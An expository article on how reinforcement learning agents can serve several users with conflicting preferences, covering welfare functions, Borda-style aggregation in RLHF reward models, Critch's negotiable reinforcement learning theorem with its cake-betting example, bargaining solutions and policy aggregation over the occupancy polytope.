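# Designing reinforcement learning agents that serve several users with different preferences

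## The problem of one agent serving several users

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The designer expresses the goal through this reward, a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent learns to make the total large. This works when one person decides what counts as success, but the goal becomes unclear when several people share the agent and want different things from it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of a couple who buy a household robot and give it conflicting commands.

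Suppose Ana wants the robot to cook dinner at six, but Ben, who takes calls next to the kitchen until seven, wants quiet. Ana's satisfaction is one reward and Ben's is another, and no action maximises both. Telling the robot to maximise reward therefore does not settle what it should do at six. Someone first has to decide how to weigh a gain for Ana against a loss for Ben.

Designers of household robots have handled such clashes in different ways. *COMMET* (2025) describes a system for robots that encounter people while working, including a second person who gives a command mid-task. A language model is given five earlier cases and picks the option that best fits "the user's preferences", so the robot still follows one person's preferences. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday requests to household robots, a robot fails if it carries out one side's request despite the conflict. It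 has to name the people or the household rule at stake and propose a compromise, an order for handling the requests, or a refusal. The question of which compromise is right remains open, and answering it requires a more exact account of what each owner gets.

### One environment, several rewards

Researchers usually describe the robot's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state is the situation at one moment, including the time, what is on the stove, and whether Ben is on a call. An action is something the robot can do in that state, and a table gives the probability that each action leads to each next state. The reward is a number that follows each action. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action, given what it has observed.

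Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, extend this description to several people by giving each one a separate reward function. The states, the actions and the probabilities stay common to everyone. When action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, user *i* receives the reward Rᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The return of user *i* is the sum of these rewards over a run, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

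Gᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. If γ = 1, it adds 1 whenever it arrives. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, researchers compare policies by their expected returns, the averages over many runs. Unlike players in a game, the users in this model need not act. The only choice to make is the single agent's policy, which affects all of them.

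With one user, any two policies can be compared by their expected returns. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a complete ordering of the policies. With two users, each policy has a pair of expected returns, one for each user, and pairs such as (10, 1) and (4, 4) have no natural order.

### Pareto optimality and three welfare functions

Some comparisons remain easy even so. The table gives invented expected returns for four policies the couple's robot could follow.

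| Policy | Ana | Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cook at six every evening | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| B: cook at seven every evening | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |
| C: cook quiet dishes at six, the rest at seven | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |
| D: as C, but leave the washing-up until morning | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |

Both owners do better under C than under D, so neither has a reason to choose D. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one user without being worse for another. This criterion rules out D, but A, B and C all meet it, so it does not resolve the conflict between Ana and Ben.

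A welfare function goes further by combining all the users' returns into one number. The sum, or utilitarian welfare, counts a unit of return equally whoever gets it, and an agent that maximises it follows A. The minimum, or Rawlsian welfare, depends only on the worst-off user's return and leads to B. The product, or Nash welfare, leads to C. It rewards a high total but falls to zero if any user gets nothing, so it protects each party from being left with nothing, as *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) points out. Each rule picks a different Pareto optimal policy here. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) accordingly treats the function that combines the returns as part of the problem's definition, and a better learning algorithm cannot supply it.

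One can also keep the sum and give the users unequal weights, but Ana and Ben then disagree about the weights instead of dinner. If Ana's return has weight *w* and Ben's has 1 − *w*, the best policy is B for *w* below 0.25, C between 0.25 and 0.4, and A above 0.4. No value of *w* makes D the best policy.

All of this assumes that a unit of return means the same thing for Ana and Ben, and there is little reason to think so. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) observe in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's own best policy unchanged but can change the policy that maximises the sum. An observer who infers rewards from behaviour therefore cannot tell the original rewards from the doubled ones. In the table, doubling Ben's returns moves the highest sum from A to C and the highest minimum from B to C. C still has the highest product, because every product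 doubles. But the product rule depends on where zero lies on each user's scale, and adding 5 to each of Ben's original returns gives A the highest product. So each of the three rules needs some information about the users that their behaviour does not reveal.

### Rankings and pairwise comparisons

One response is to ask users only to rank the options. Under a voting rule called the Borda count, each voter who ranks *m* options gives *m* − 1 points to their favourite, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero for the last. The option with the most points wins.

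Suppose five housemates share a robot for one afternoon. Three of them rank cooking first, cleaning second and gardening third. The other two rank cleaning first, gardening second and cooking third. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Cooking gets 6 points, cleaning 3 + 4 = 7, and gardening 2. Cleaning wins, although three of the five would rather have the robot cook. The Borda count favours an option that nobody ranks low over one that a narrow majority likes best, which some may consider a merit and others a fault. It also doesn't account for how much each housemate cares.

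Rankings matter beyond household robots because developers train language models on data similar to rankings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model, a function *r* that gives every answer a score. They normally use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* with probability σ(r(*y*) − r(*y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a preference rate of 60 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 0.41. The developers choose the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. In the third stage, reinforcement learning trains the language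 model to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

The 60 per cent could come from people who all waver, or from a group in which six in ten firmly want one thing and the rest firmly want the other. A single score does not distinguish the two cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that where people really disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to combining their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it. They also find that the fitted rewards rank answers exactly as the Borda count does if the true preference rates are known for every pair of answers and the model can score each answer separately. For the five housemates, with every pair of tasks compared equally often, the reward model would put cleaning first. Real training data cover only a small part of the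 possible comparisons, so the match is looser in practice. Developers must first choose whom to ask, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) treats this choice as a question for social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

### Aggregation and negotiation

The methods so far all produce agents that use a fixed rule to combine the users' preferences, given as rewards, rankings or comparisons, and act on the result. We can call these preference-aggregation agents. A negotiation-based agent instead gets its policy from offers, concessions or agreed terms among the users or their representatives.

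*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes the parts of an automated negotiation. Each negotiating program has a private utility function, which scores every possible offer, and a reservation value, which is what it gets without a deal. A protocol sets who may propose or accept at each turn, and an offer becomes an agreement only when everyone accepts it. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a two-party version in which the parties take turns until a deadline, and both receive zero if they have not agreed by then.

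The result can depend on each party's fallback, which is what they get without a deal. If Critch's couple bought separate robots instead of sharing one, Ana might get a return of 5 and Ben a return of 2. Ben would then refuse policy A, which gives him 1, and Ana would refuse policy B, which gives her 4. Only C makes both of them better off than separate robots would. Maximizing the sum of their returns selects A, which Ben would refuse, and maximizing the minimum selects B, which Ana would refuse.

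With negotiation, the designer needs neither a common scale nor access to everyone's private utilities. Unlike aggregation, however, negotiation can end without an agreement, or with one like policy D when both parties prefer C. Researchers therefore measure how often negotiators agree and how far their agreements fall from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no party can do better without another doing worse.

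Some systems combine negotiation with aggregation. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), two copies of a language model take on different personas and bargain in dialogue over an answer, while reinforcement learning updates one copy according to a fixed collective score. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) is closer to aggregation, although users give the robot arguments for their preferences. An algorithm checks whether the preferences really conflict before it selects a winner.

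### Four design questions

Whether an agent aggregates or negotiates, its designer has to decide over what period its policy should be best. Static optimality means being best for fixed preferences and weights, judged at one moment, while dynamic optimality means remaining best as observations arrive, past benefits add up and preferences change. The same distinction arises in choosing where to apply a welfare function. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) separates applying it to each run from applying it to the average over runs, and *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds applying it at every step. Suppose the robot serves one of two owners each evening for ten evenings, and each evening is worth 1 to the owner served and 0 to the other. If it alternates, each owner ends with 5, so the product of their returns is 25, although the product for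 any single evening is zero. If it instead tosses a coin once and gives all ten evenings to the winner, the product is zero in every run. The average returns over runs are still 5 and 5, with a product of 25, so averages alone don't distinguish this lottery from alternating.

People may also object to how a decision was made, regardless of what they got from it. An agent can therefore be judged by outcome, meaning what each user ends up with, or by process, meaning how the decision was reached, including how much influence each user had. Users with equal influence may not benefit equally. If Ana and Ben take turns giving orders, and the robot cooks well but cleans badly, the one who orders meals gains more. Whether an outcome seems fair can also depend on when it is assessed. In their paper on fairness over time, Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to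 two countries. One plan gives the first country all its 40,000 doses in two months and then supplies the second; the other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans deliver the same totals, but after two months the first plan has left one country with nothing. To avoid this, an agent needs a record of what each user has received.

The problem also depends on who can communicate what to whom. The agent-user channel covers what a user may tell or show the agent, and what the agent may ask or reveal. The user-user channel covers what users can learn from, say to or agree with one another. A private channel to the agent protects secrets but can encourage exaggeration. If the robot maximises the sum and takes users' reports as true, Ben can double his stated rewards to move it from A to C, which raises his true return from 1 to 3. A rule is strategyproof if no user can gain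 by misreporting.

Which of these problems are worth solving depends on the setting. A couple sharing one kitchen can have only one dinner time, but a manufacturer can ship several policies. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) assigns a population of users to a smaller set of policies, choosing the policies and the assignment to maximise a welfare function. In an office, some users have authority over others, a case that Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include in their tests in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. Weighting users equally would be odd there, although a designer would need to justify unequal weights in a home.

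Different kinds of evidence answer different questions about how an agent should serve several users. Theorems can prove that a rule is optimal or strategyproof, or that no rule can be, wherever their assumptions hold. Simulations can show how a rule performs over many runs and where it fails, but only for preferences that the experimenter has specified. Experiments with people can show whether users report their preferences honestly, reach agreement and accept the result, usually on one task and over a short period. Deployments can show what happens with real users and real stakes, but without a comparison group they seldom show which part of the design caused the outcome.

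## Theorems on bargaining over a shared policy

Among the welfare functions, the weighted sum has a well-known theorem in its favour. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, imagined an observer who ranks options on behalf of a group. Each option is a lottery, meaning that chance decides which outcome follows, and each person has a utility function that gives every outcome a number. Harsanyi assumed that the members and the observer all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Mongin (1994) writes the conclusion as a formula for the observer's utility:

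u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities, and the a's and b are constants. The proof uses the fact that expected utility is an average. Each member and the observer value a fair coin toss between two lotteries at the midpoint of their values for the two lotteries. Because the observer is indifferent whenever all the members are, the observer's valuation must be a function of theirs. This function always maps midpoints to midpoints, so it has to be linear.

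Harsanyi's theorem excludes the product of expected returns as an objective. Suppose one policy gives two users expected returns of 10 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 10. The product is 10 for either policy but about 30 for a coin toss between them. Someone who ranks lotteries by expected utility cannot prefer a coin toss between two options to both of the options. So a designer who thinks the coin toss is fairer has to reject Harsanyi's assumption that the observer ranks lotteries this way. A designer who accepts the assumption still has to find the weights, because the theorem doesn't determine them.

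The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's group members all face the same lotteries, so they can differ in what they want but not in what they expect to happen. Many real disagreements are about what will happen. Two owners of a robot may both want dinner to be ready when Ben's last call ends, but disagree about when the call will end.

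### When users hold different beliefs

Critch's paper on negotiable reinforcement learning extends the theorem to such users. It describes each user's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP where the agent receives observations, such as sensor readings, instead of seeing the state directly. User *j*'s POMDP contains the probabilities that *j* assigns to each change of state and each observation, along with a utility function Uⱼ over whole sequences of states. The users must agree on the possible actions and observations and the number of steps, but they may disagree about everything else, including what states the world can be in.

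A policy π then has an expected utility Eⱼ[Uⱼ; π] for each user, calculated with that user's own probabilities. Critch first proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises

w₁ E₁[U₁; π] + w₂ E₂[U₂; π]

for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Pareto optimal here has a slightly weaker meaning than usual, namely that no other policy is strictly better for both users. The proof requires that the agent can choose between policies by lottery. To see why, suppose policy C in the table for Ana and Ben were worth only 6.8 to Ana and 2.2 to Ben. No other policy in the table would be better for both of them, and yet no weights would select C. But a coin toss between A and B gives them 7 and 2.5, so once lotteries are available C is no longer Pareto optimal.

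The second step combines the two users' problems into one problem for a single agent. Before the agent starts, a coin weighted w₁ to w₂ selects user 1 or user 2, and the agent never sees the result. If the coin selects user i, the world works as user i believes and user i's utility counts. The agent's expected utility then equals the weighted sum above, so a policy is Pareto optimal for the two users when it is optimal for a single agent facing this mixture.

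Such an agent would use its observations to guess how the coin fell. By Bayes' rule, its belief in side *j* after a history *h*, made up of observations *o* and past actions *a*, is proportional to wⱼ Pⱼ(*o* | *a*), where Pⱼ(*o* | *a*) is the probability that user *j* gave in advance to those observations if the agent took those actions. The agent therefore chooses its next action, or a lottery α over actions, to maximise

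w₁ P₁(*o* | *a*) E₁[U₁ | *h*, α] + w₂ P₂(*o* | *a*) E₂[U₂ | *h*, α]

One solves Critch's recursion backwards from the last step, taking the later choices as given when working out the earlier ones.

The formula has two consequences for the design of a shared agent. First, the agent evaluates each user's utility with that user's own beliefs, so it never has to decide whose forecast is right before it acts. Second, each user's weight is multiplied by the probability that the user assigned to what the agent then observed, so priority shifts towards whoever predicted better. If the users have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and their ratio stays constant, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case.

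These shifts build up. If Ana gave each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and Ben gave each 0.5, weights that started at 1:1 end at about 6:1 in Ana's favor. The subject of the observations makes no difference either, so if the robot can see outside, a user who forecasts the weather well gains more say over dinner.

### The cake example

Critch illustrates the result with Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to find a cake. It can give the whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The robot's camera will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice thinks red is 90 per cent likely and Bob thinks green is 90 per cent likely, and each knows what the other thinks. The tint does not affect how much either of them values the cake.

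An even split gives Alice and Bob a utility of 20 each. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, because she assigns red a probability of 0.9. Bob also expects 27, because he assigns green the same probability. Both therefore prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour, to the even split.

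The recursion gives the same policy. The weights start at 1:1. If the camera shows red, to which Alice gave a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, the weights become 9:1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200, and giving it to Bob scores 30, so Alice gets the cake. If the camera shows green, the weights become 1:9 and Bob gets the cake.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*, whatever the camera shows. Giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). For the robot to give Alice everything after red, 30*r* must be at least 20, so *r* must be at least 2/3. For it to give Bob everything after green, 30(1 − *r*) must be at least 20, so *r* can be at most 1/3, and no value of *r* meets both conditions. Letting the colour break ties doesn't help. The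 top score is tied only at *r* = 1/3, between splitting the cake and giving it to Bob, and at *r* = 2/3, between splitting it and giving it to Alice, so at either weight one of them never gets the whole cake.

Fixed weights reach some Pareto optimal policies, such as always giving Alice the cake, but they miss the policy in the middle, which both users would choose over an even split. The following table shows the results for the other combinations, using Critch's numbers.

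| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always all to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 0.95 |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: split | 29 | 18 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 27 | 27 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Red: split. Green: all to Bob | 18 | 29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Always all to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 0.05 |
| Always split | 20 | 20 | none |

The bet is the best policy for a wide range of starting weights because Alice and Bob disagree so strongly. If each assigned only 60 per cent probability to their favoured colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and both would rather split the cake. The weights would still move from 1:1 to 3:2 after the observation, but not far enough to change the robot's action.

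### A small experiment

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, restated the theorem and built an agent that follows it. They stated explicitly that the policy is Pareto optimal *ex ante*, that is, as the users judge it before the agent acts. They also identified the shifting weights with the agent's belief about the hidden coin, so a designer can use existing POMDP methods. Because that belief can take any value between 0 and 1, they used point-based value iteration, which calculates the value of acting at a finite sample of beliefs, 331 in their case, and uses the results to build a policy for all beliefs.

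They tested the agent in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. User 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. User 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it had not aimed for. In the first run, every move worked. The agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight moves it turned round and went to goal 1. User 2 had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of the weights had moved by a factor of about six in user 1's favour.

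In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. User 1 had considered this impossible, so user 1's weight dropped to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. The formula can never raise a weight from zero, so a user who is certain of something and turns out to be wrong loses all influence for the rest of the run, even if all of that user's other predictions were excellent.

The experiment confirms that the agent behaves as the theorem requires, but this result was almost certain in advance. The machine learning conference that accepted the paper also published its reviews (NIPS, 2018). One reviewer asked for tests in which the agent cannot see the state, since the theory is about such cases and the grid was fully visible. Another objected to the name "reinforcement learning" because the agent knows both users' models in advance and calculates its actions from them, which is planning.

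### Common knowledge and lost bets

The theorem requires the users to have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. In practice, Alice would learn something from Bob's willingness to bet on green and might want to revise her own beliefs. Critch assumes that this process has finished, so neither user wants to revise further.

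*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, put it back, and privately tell an observer how likely they think it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other person did too, and so reports 10 per cent. If both report 10 per cent, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even. An agent that took each user's report at face value would act as if the number were very likely to be odd.

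If the two people heard each other's reports, they would reach the right answer themselves. Mongin connects this to Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that people who start from the same probabilities must agree if their final probabilities are common knowledge. So if Alice and Bob still disagree after sharing everything, they must have started from different probabilities. Critch's theorem covers this case, but users who merely have different information would do better to share it. Critch suggests that they might even trade it, with one user giving up some weight in return for what the other has seen. How to organise such a trade is an open problem, and so is getting users to state their beliefs honestly or as exact probabilities.

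Even with common knowledge, one user loses the bet. If the cake looks red, Bob gets nothing, although the split he gave up would have been worth 20. Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward the losing user could still expect in their grid world by running 100 simulations from each point in a run. In the first run, user 2's expected reward fell sharply only when the agent turned towards goal 1. The researchers warn that a user in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

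Whether users keep to the policy therefore depends on what they can do after the observation. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a fallback worth 10 that they can still take after seeing the colour. Bob would leave after red. To keep him, the robot could toss a coin after red to decide whether to give Alice the whole cake or split it evenly, which is worth 25 to her and 10 to him on average. After green, it would do the same with their roles reversed. Each of them would then expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 at the start. This is better than an even split, but it gives up half the gain from the original bet. The full 27 is available only if both are bound by the agreement or choose to honour it. People may also refuse such terms from the outset. One of the NIPS reviewers doubted that users would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often seem to prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient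 one that favours someone else.

### Spurious unanimity

Some economists object to the bet even if both users want it and neither would back out. Mongin calls an agreement spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to end the country's old way of life. The other wants the old way of life to continue and expects the bridge only to add a little convenience. Mongin argues that an observer who wants to respect their judgement needs a reason to favour the bridge, and the only reasons available are the two groups' own. Because those reasons conflict, the observer has no reason to favour the bridge or to oppose it, despite the unanimous preference.

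In the version by Gilboa and colleagues, two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At 85 per cent, the duel has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 for each, so both prefer to fight. But whoever wins, the two payoffs add up to −4.

The cake bet has the same structure. Whichever colour appears, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while an even split produces 40. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose counting one option as better for everybody only if everybody prefers it and there is a single set of beliefs under which they would all still prefer it. If both believe the chance of red is *q*, Alice prefers the bet when 30*q* exceeds 20, and Bob prefers it when 30(1 − *q*) exceeds 20. No value of *q* satisfies both conditions, so the bet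 fails the test.

A 2004 paper by Gilboa and colleagues proves a theorem that leads to a different design for the agent. It requires the observer to be indifferent between two options whenever all the members are, but only if the members agree on the options' probabilities. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the observer's beliefs a weighted sum of the members' beliefs. An agent that gave Alice and Bob equal weight in both sums would put the chance of red at 50 per cent, value the bet at 15 for each of them, and split the cake.

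Mongin reports a theorem that, when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, an observer with a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can respect every unanimous preference only by copying one person's beliefs or one person's tastes. Under a stronger form of the requirement, the observer cannot do it at all. Critch's agent respects every unanimous preference but has no single set of beliefs, while the averaging agent has one but will sometimes act against a preference that both users share.

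Averaging does not guarantee good judgement either. In the urn example, it assigns a probability of 10 per cent to an event that is certain. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls the underlying problem complementary ignorance and notes that it also affects the restricted condition, since people may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the other knows. Economists are still looking for the right restriction. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) builds on one that requires society to follow unanimous preferences when people's tastes agree, even if their beliefs differ.

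A defender of Critch's agent can reply that Alice and Bob may accept the policy in advance. Their robot is then carrying out terms they chose, whereas the objection concerns what an outside observer should prefer on a group's behalf. The economists leave room for this reply. Mongin criticises the principle that a social observer should share unanimous preferences, but not the separate, democratic principle that what citizens unanimously decide should be done. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim that the agreement between the two men does not justify the duel, but not that the duel should be prevented.

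The reply is convincing for two owners who know each other's beliefs, understand that one of them will lose, and could have refused. It is much less convincing when a company infers its users' beliefs and preferences from their behaviour and calculates a bet they would supposedly accept. Those users have not decided anything, and the company is in the position of Mongin's observer. For these users, the averaging agent or an even split seems safer.

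### Fallbacks and the Nash bargaining solution

Users who accept the bet-like policies still have to choose among them. Always giving Alice the cake is Pareto optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. Critch notes that the theorem does not solve the problems of choosing the starting weights and leaving both users better off than they would be without a deal.

Bargaining theory has had an answer since 1950, when the mathematician Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to select one point on the Pareto frontier. If the users' fallbacks are worth d₁ and d₂, the Nash bargaining solution is the available pair of utilities (v₁, v₂), neither below its fallback, that maximises

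(v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂)

The Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The result must be Pareto optimal. It must treat the users alike if their situations are alike. Changing the scale or zero point of a user's utility must not affect the result, and neither must removing options the users would not have chosen.

Adding a constant to a user's returns raises that user's fallback by the same amount, so the bargaining solution, unlike Nash welfare, does not depend on where zero lies on each user's scale. Ana and Ben have fallbacks of 5 and 2. Policy C gives them gains of 2 and 1 over those fallbacks, and the product of these gains is 2. No lottery between C and either A or B gives a higher product, so C is the solution.

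For Alice and Bob, the solution depends on their fallbacks, meaning how well each could do alone. If both fallbacks are 0, the solution is the bet, which gives each of them 27. If Alice's fallback is 25 and Bob's is still 0, the bet gives gains of 2 for Alice and 27 for Bob, with a product of 54. The policy that gives Alice everything after red and splits the cake after green gives gains of 4 and 18, with a product of 72, so it becomes the solution. Bob now gets 18 instead of 27 because Alice's fallback improved, even though his own preferences and beliefs haven't changed.

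The solution can also supply the missing weights, but the weights alone do not always determine the policy. If Alice's fallback is 24, the highest product comes from a lottery between those two policies, which gives Alice 28.5 and Bob 20.25. With a starting weight of 9/11 for Alice, both policies and every lottery between them score the same. The designer therefore has to tell the agent which lottery to use, in this case the one that chooses the policy favouring Alice with probability 3/4. Critch describes this difficulty in general terms and suggests changing the utilities slightly to avoid ties.

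Nash's four conditions are reasonable but not compulsory. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, prove that a different set of four also leads to exactly one solution, which differs from Nash's. Choosing between the two solutions requires a judgement about fairness that the theorems don't settle. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derives his solution a second way, by modelling the negotiation itself as a game and working out the moves that the players would make. The same formula can therefore serve as a fixed rule in a preference-aggregation agent or as a prediction of where a negotiation will end. Both uses require the true fallbacks, but Alice would gain by claiming a fallback of 25 whether or not she had it.

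## Theorems and computations on combining rewards and votes

A designer who doesn't know the users' true fallbacks cannot rely on the Nash bargaining solution. The designer may add up the users' rewards instead, but the result depends heavily on how each user's rewards are scaled.

Suppose the couple's robot has a free hour in which it can iron Ana's shirts or clean Ben's bicycle. Ironing is worth 3 to Ana and 0 to Ben, while cleaning the bicycle is worth 0 to Ana and 2 to Ben. If the robot maximizes the sum of their rewards, it irons. As with the dinner policies, doubling Ben's rewards changes the result but not his preferences, and the robot now cleans the bicycle because that gives a sum of 4 rather than 3. By contrast, if the robot can decide by lottery and maximizes the smaller of the two expected rewards, it irons with probability 0.4 before the doubling and 4/7 after it, so the doubling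 makes it clean Ben's bicycle less often.

The designer could rescale each user's returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes the arbitrary units, but it treats a mild preference and a desperate one as equally strong. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari and colleagues instead use each user's ranking of the policies, which rescaling doesn't change. An agent with 243 states and six actions has more than 10¹⁸⁹ policies to rank, even if it never chooses actions at random, so they measure the volume of a set of policies instead of counting its members.

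### The occupancy polytope

Any policy leads the agent to spend a certain share of its time in each state taking each action. The occupancy measure d(*s*, *a*) records these shares, with later steps counting for less if returns are discounted. The shares cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. They must also balance, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from another step:

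Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here p₀(*s*) is the probability of starting in state *s*, and P gives the probabilities of moving between states. All these conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces like a cube, usually in many more dimensions. Every point in the polytope corresponds to a policy. The probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s* is d(*s*, *a*) divided by the total of d over all actions in that state.

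User *i*'s expected return is, up to a constant factor, the sum of d(*s*, *a*) Rᵢ(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions. This sum is linear on the polytope, so a point halfway between two policies gives each user the average of that user's returns from the two policies.

For the five housemates in the earlier voting example, the polytope is simple enough to draw. Their robot has one state and three actions, so the polytope is a triangle. Its corners stand for always cooking, always cleaning and always gardening, and the other points stand for ways of dividing time between the chores. Suppose each housemate's reward is 2 for their favourite chore, 1 for the next and 0 for the last. As before, three housemates rank cooking first and cleaning second, and the other two rank cleaning first and cooking last.

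A policy's rank for a user is the share of the polytope's volume, or here the triangle's area, taken up by policies the user likes less. For the three users who prefer cooking, nonstop cleaning has a return of 1. Half of the triangle gives them less, so nonstop cleaning has a rank of 0.5. An even split between cooking and cleaning gives them 1.5 and has a rank of 0.875. Doubling their rewards changes neither rank.

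### Vetoes, quantiles and votes

With ranks defined this way, Alamdari and colleagues can adapt several rules from social choice theory. One is the proportional veto core, which contains the policies that no group of users can block. A group with 60 per cent of the users can block 60 per cent of the policies. More exactly, it can block a policy if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to that policy and the set fills more than 40 per cent of the polytope. For the housemates, the core contains the policies in which the robot cooks for between 11 and 55 per cent of the time and cleans for the rest. All five housemates together block any policy that includes gardening, since they all prefer cleaning.

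The core always contains at least one policy, up to a small tolerance. An algorithm can find one by having each of the *n* users in turn remove slightly less than 1/*n* of the polytope's volume, choosing the policies they like least among those left. Some volume remains, and the algorithm picks the point in it with the highest sum of returns. This choice again depends on the scale of each user's returns unless the designer normalises them first.

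Quantile fairness protects individual users. A policy is *q*-quantile fair if every user gives it a rank of at least *q*. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves 1/e, or about 0.37, however many users there are and however much they disagree. The polytope's centre of mass is such a policy. Any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, by Grünbaum's inequality. Returns are linear, so the policies a user likes less than the centre make up one side of such a cut.

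With ℓ combinations of state and action, the exact guarantee is (1 − 1/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1), which is 4/9 for the triangle. No higher guarantee is possible. Imagine three housemates who each object to a different chore. At least one chore takes up a third of the time or more, and the person who objects to it can rank the policy no higher than 4/9. (The published proof instead gives each user one action to want, but for three actions that example allows a rank of 5/9.)

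The centre of mass doesn't depend on what the users want, and a much better policy may exist. The max-quantile rule therefore maximises *q*. For each trial value, it computes the return each user would need and uses a linear program to check whether any policy gives all users their required returns. The five housemates would get a robot that cooks a third of the time and cleans the rest, which all of them rank at 7/9. The answer would be the same if 300 people preferred cooking and only two preferred cleaning, since the rule doesn't depend on how many users hold each preference.

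The voting rules do depend on how many users hold each preference. Under approval voting, a user approves every policy whose rank reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, no policy satisfies all five housemates, so the three who prefer cooking prevail, and the robot must cook for at least 37 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 1, users approve only their favourite policies, and the robot always cooks. The Borda version adds up the ranks, and the robot cooks for 3/11 of the time and cleans for 8/11, whereas the ordinary Borda count over the three chores had it cleaning all the time.

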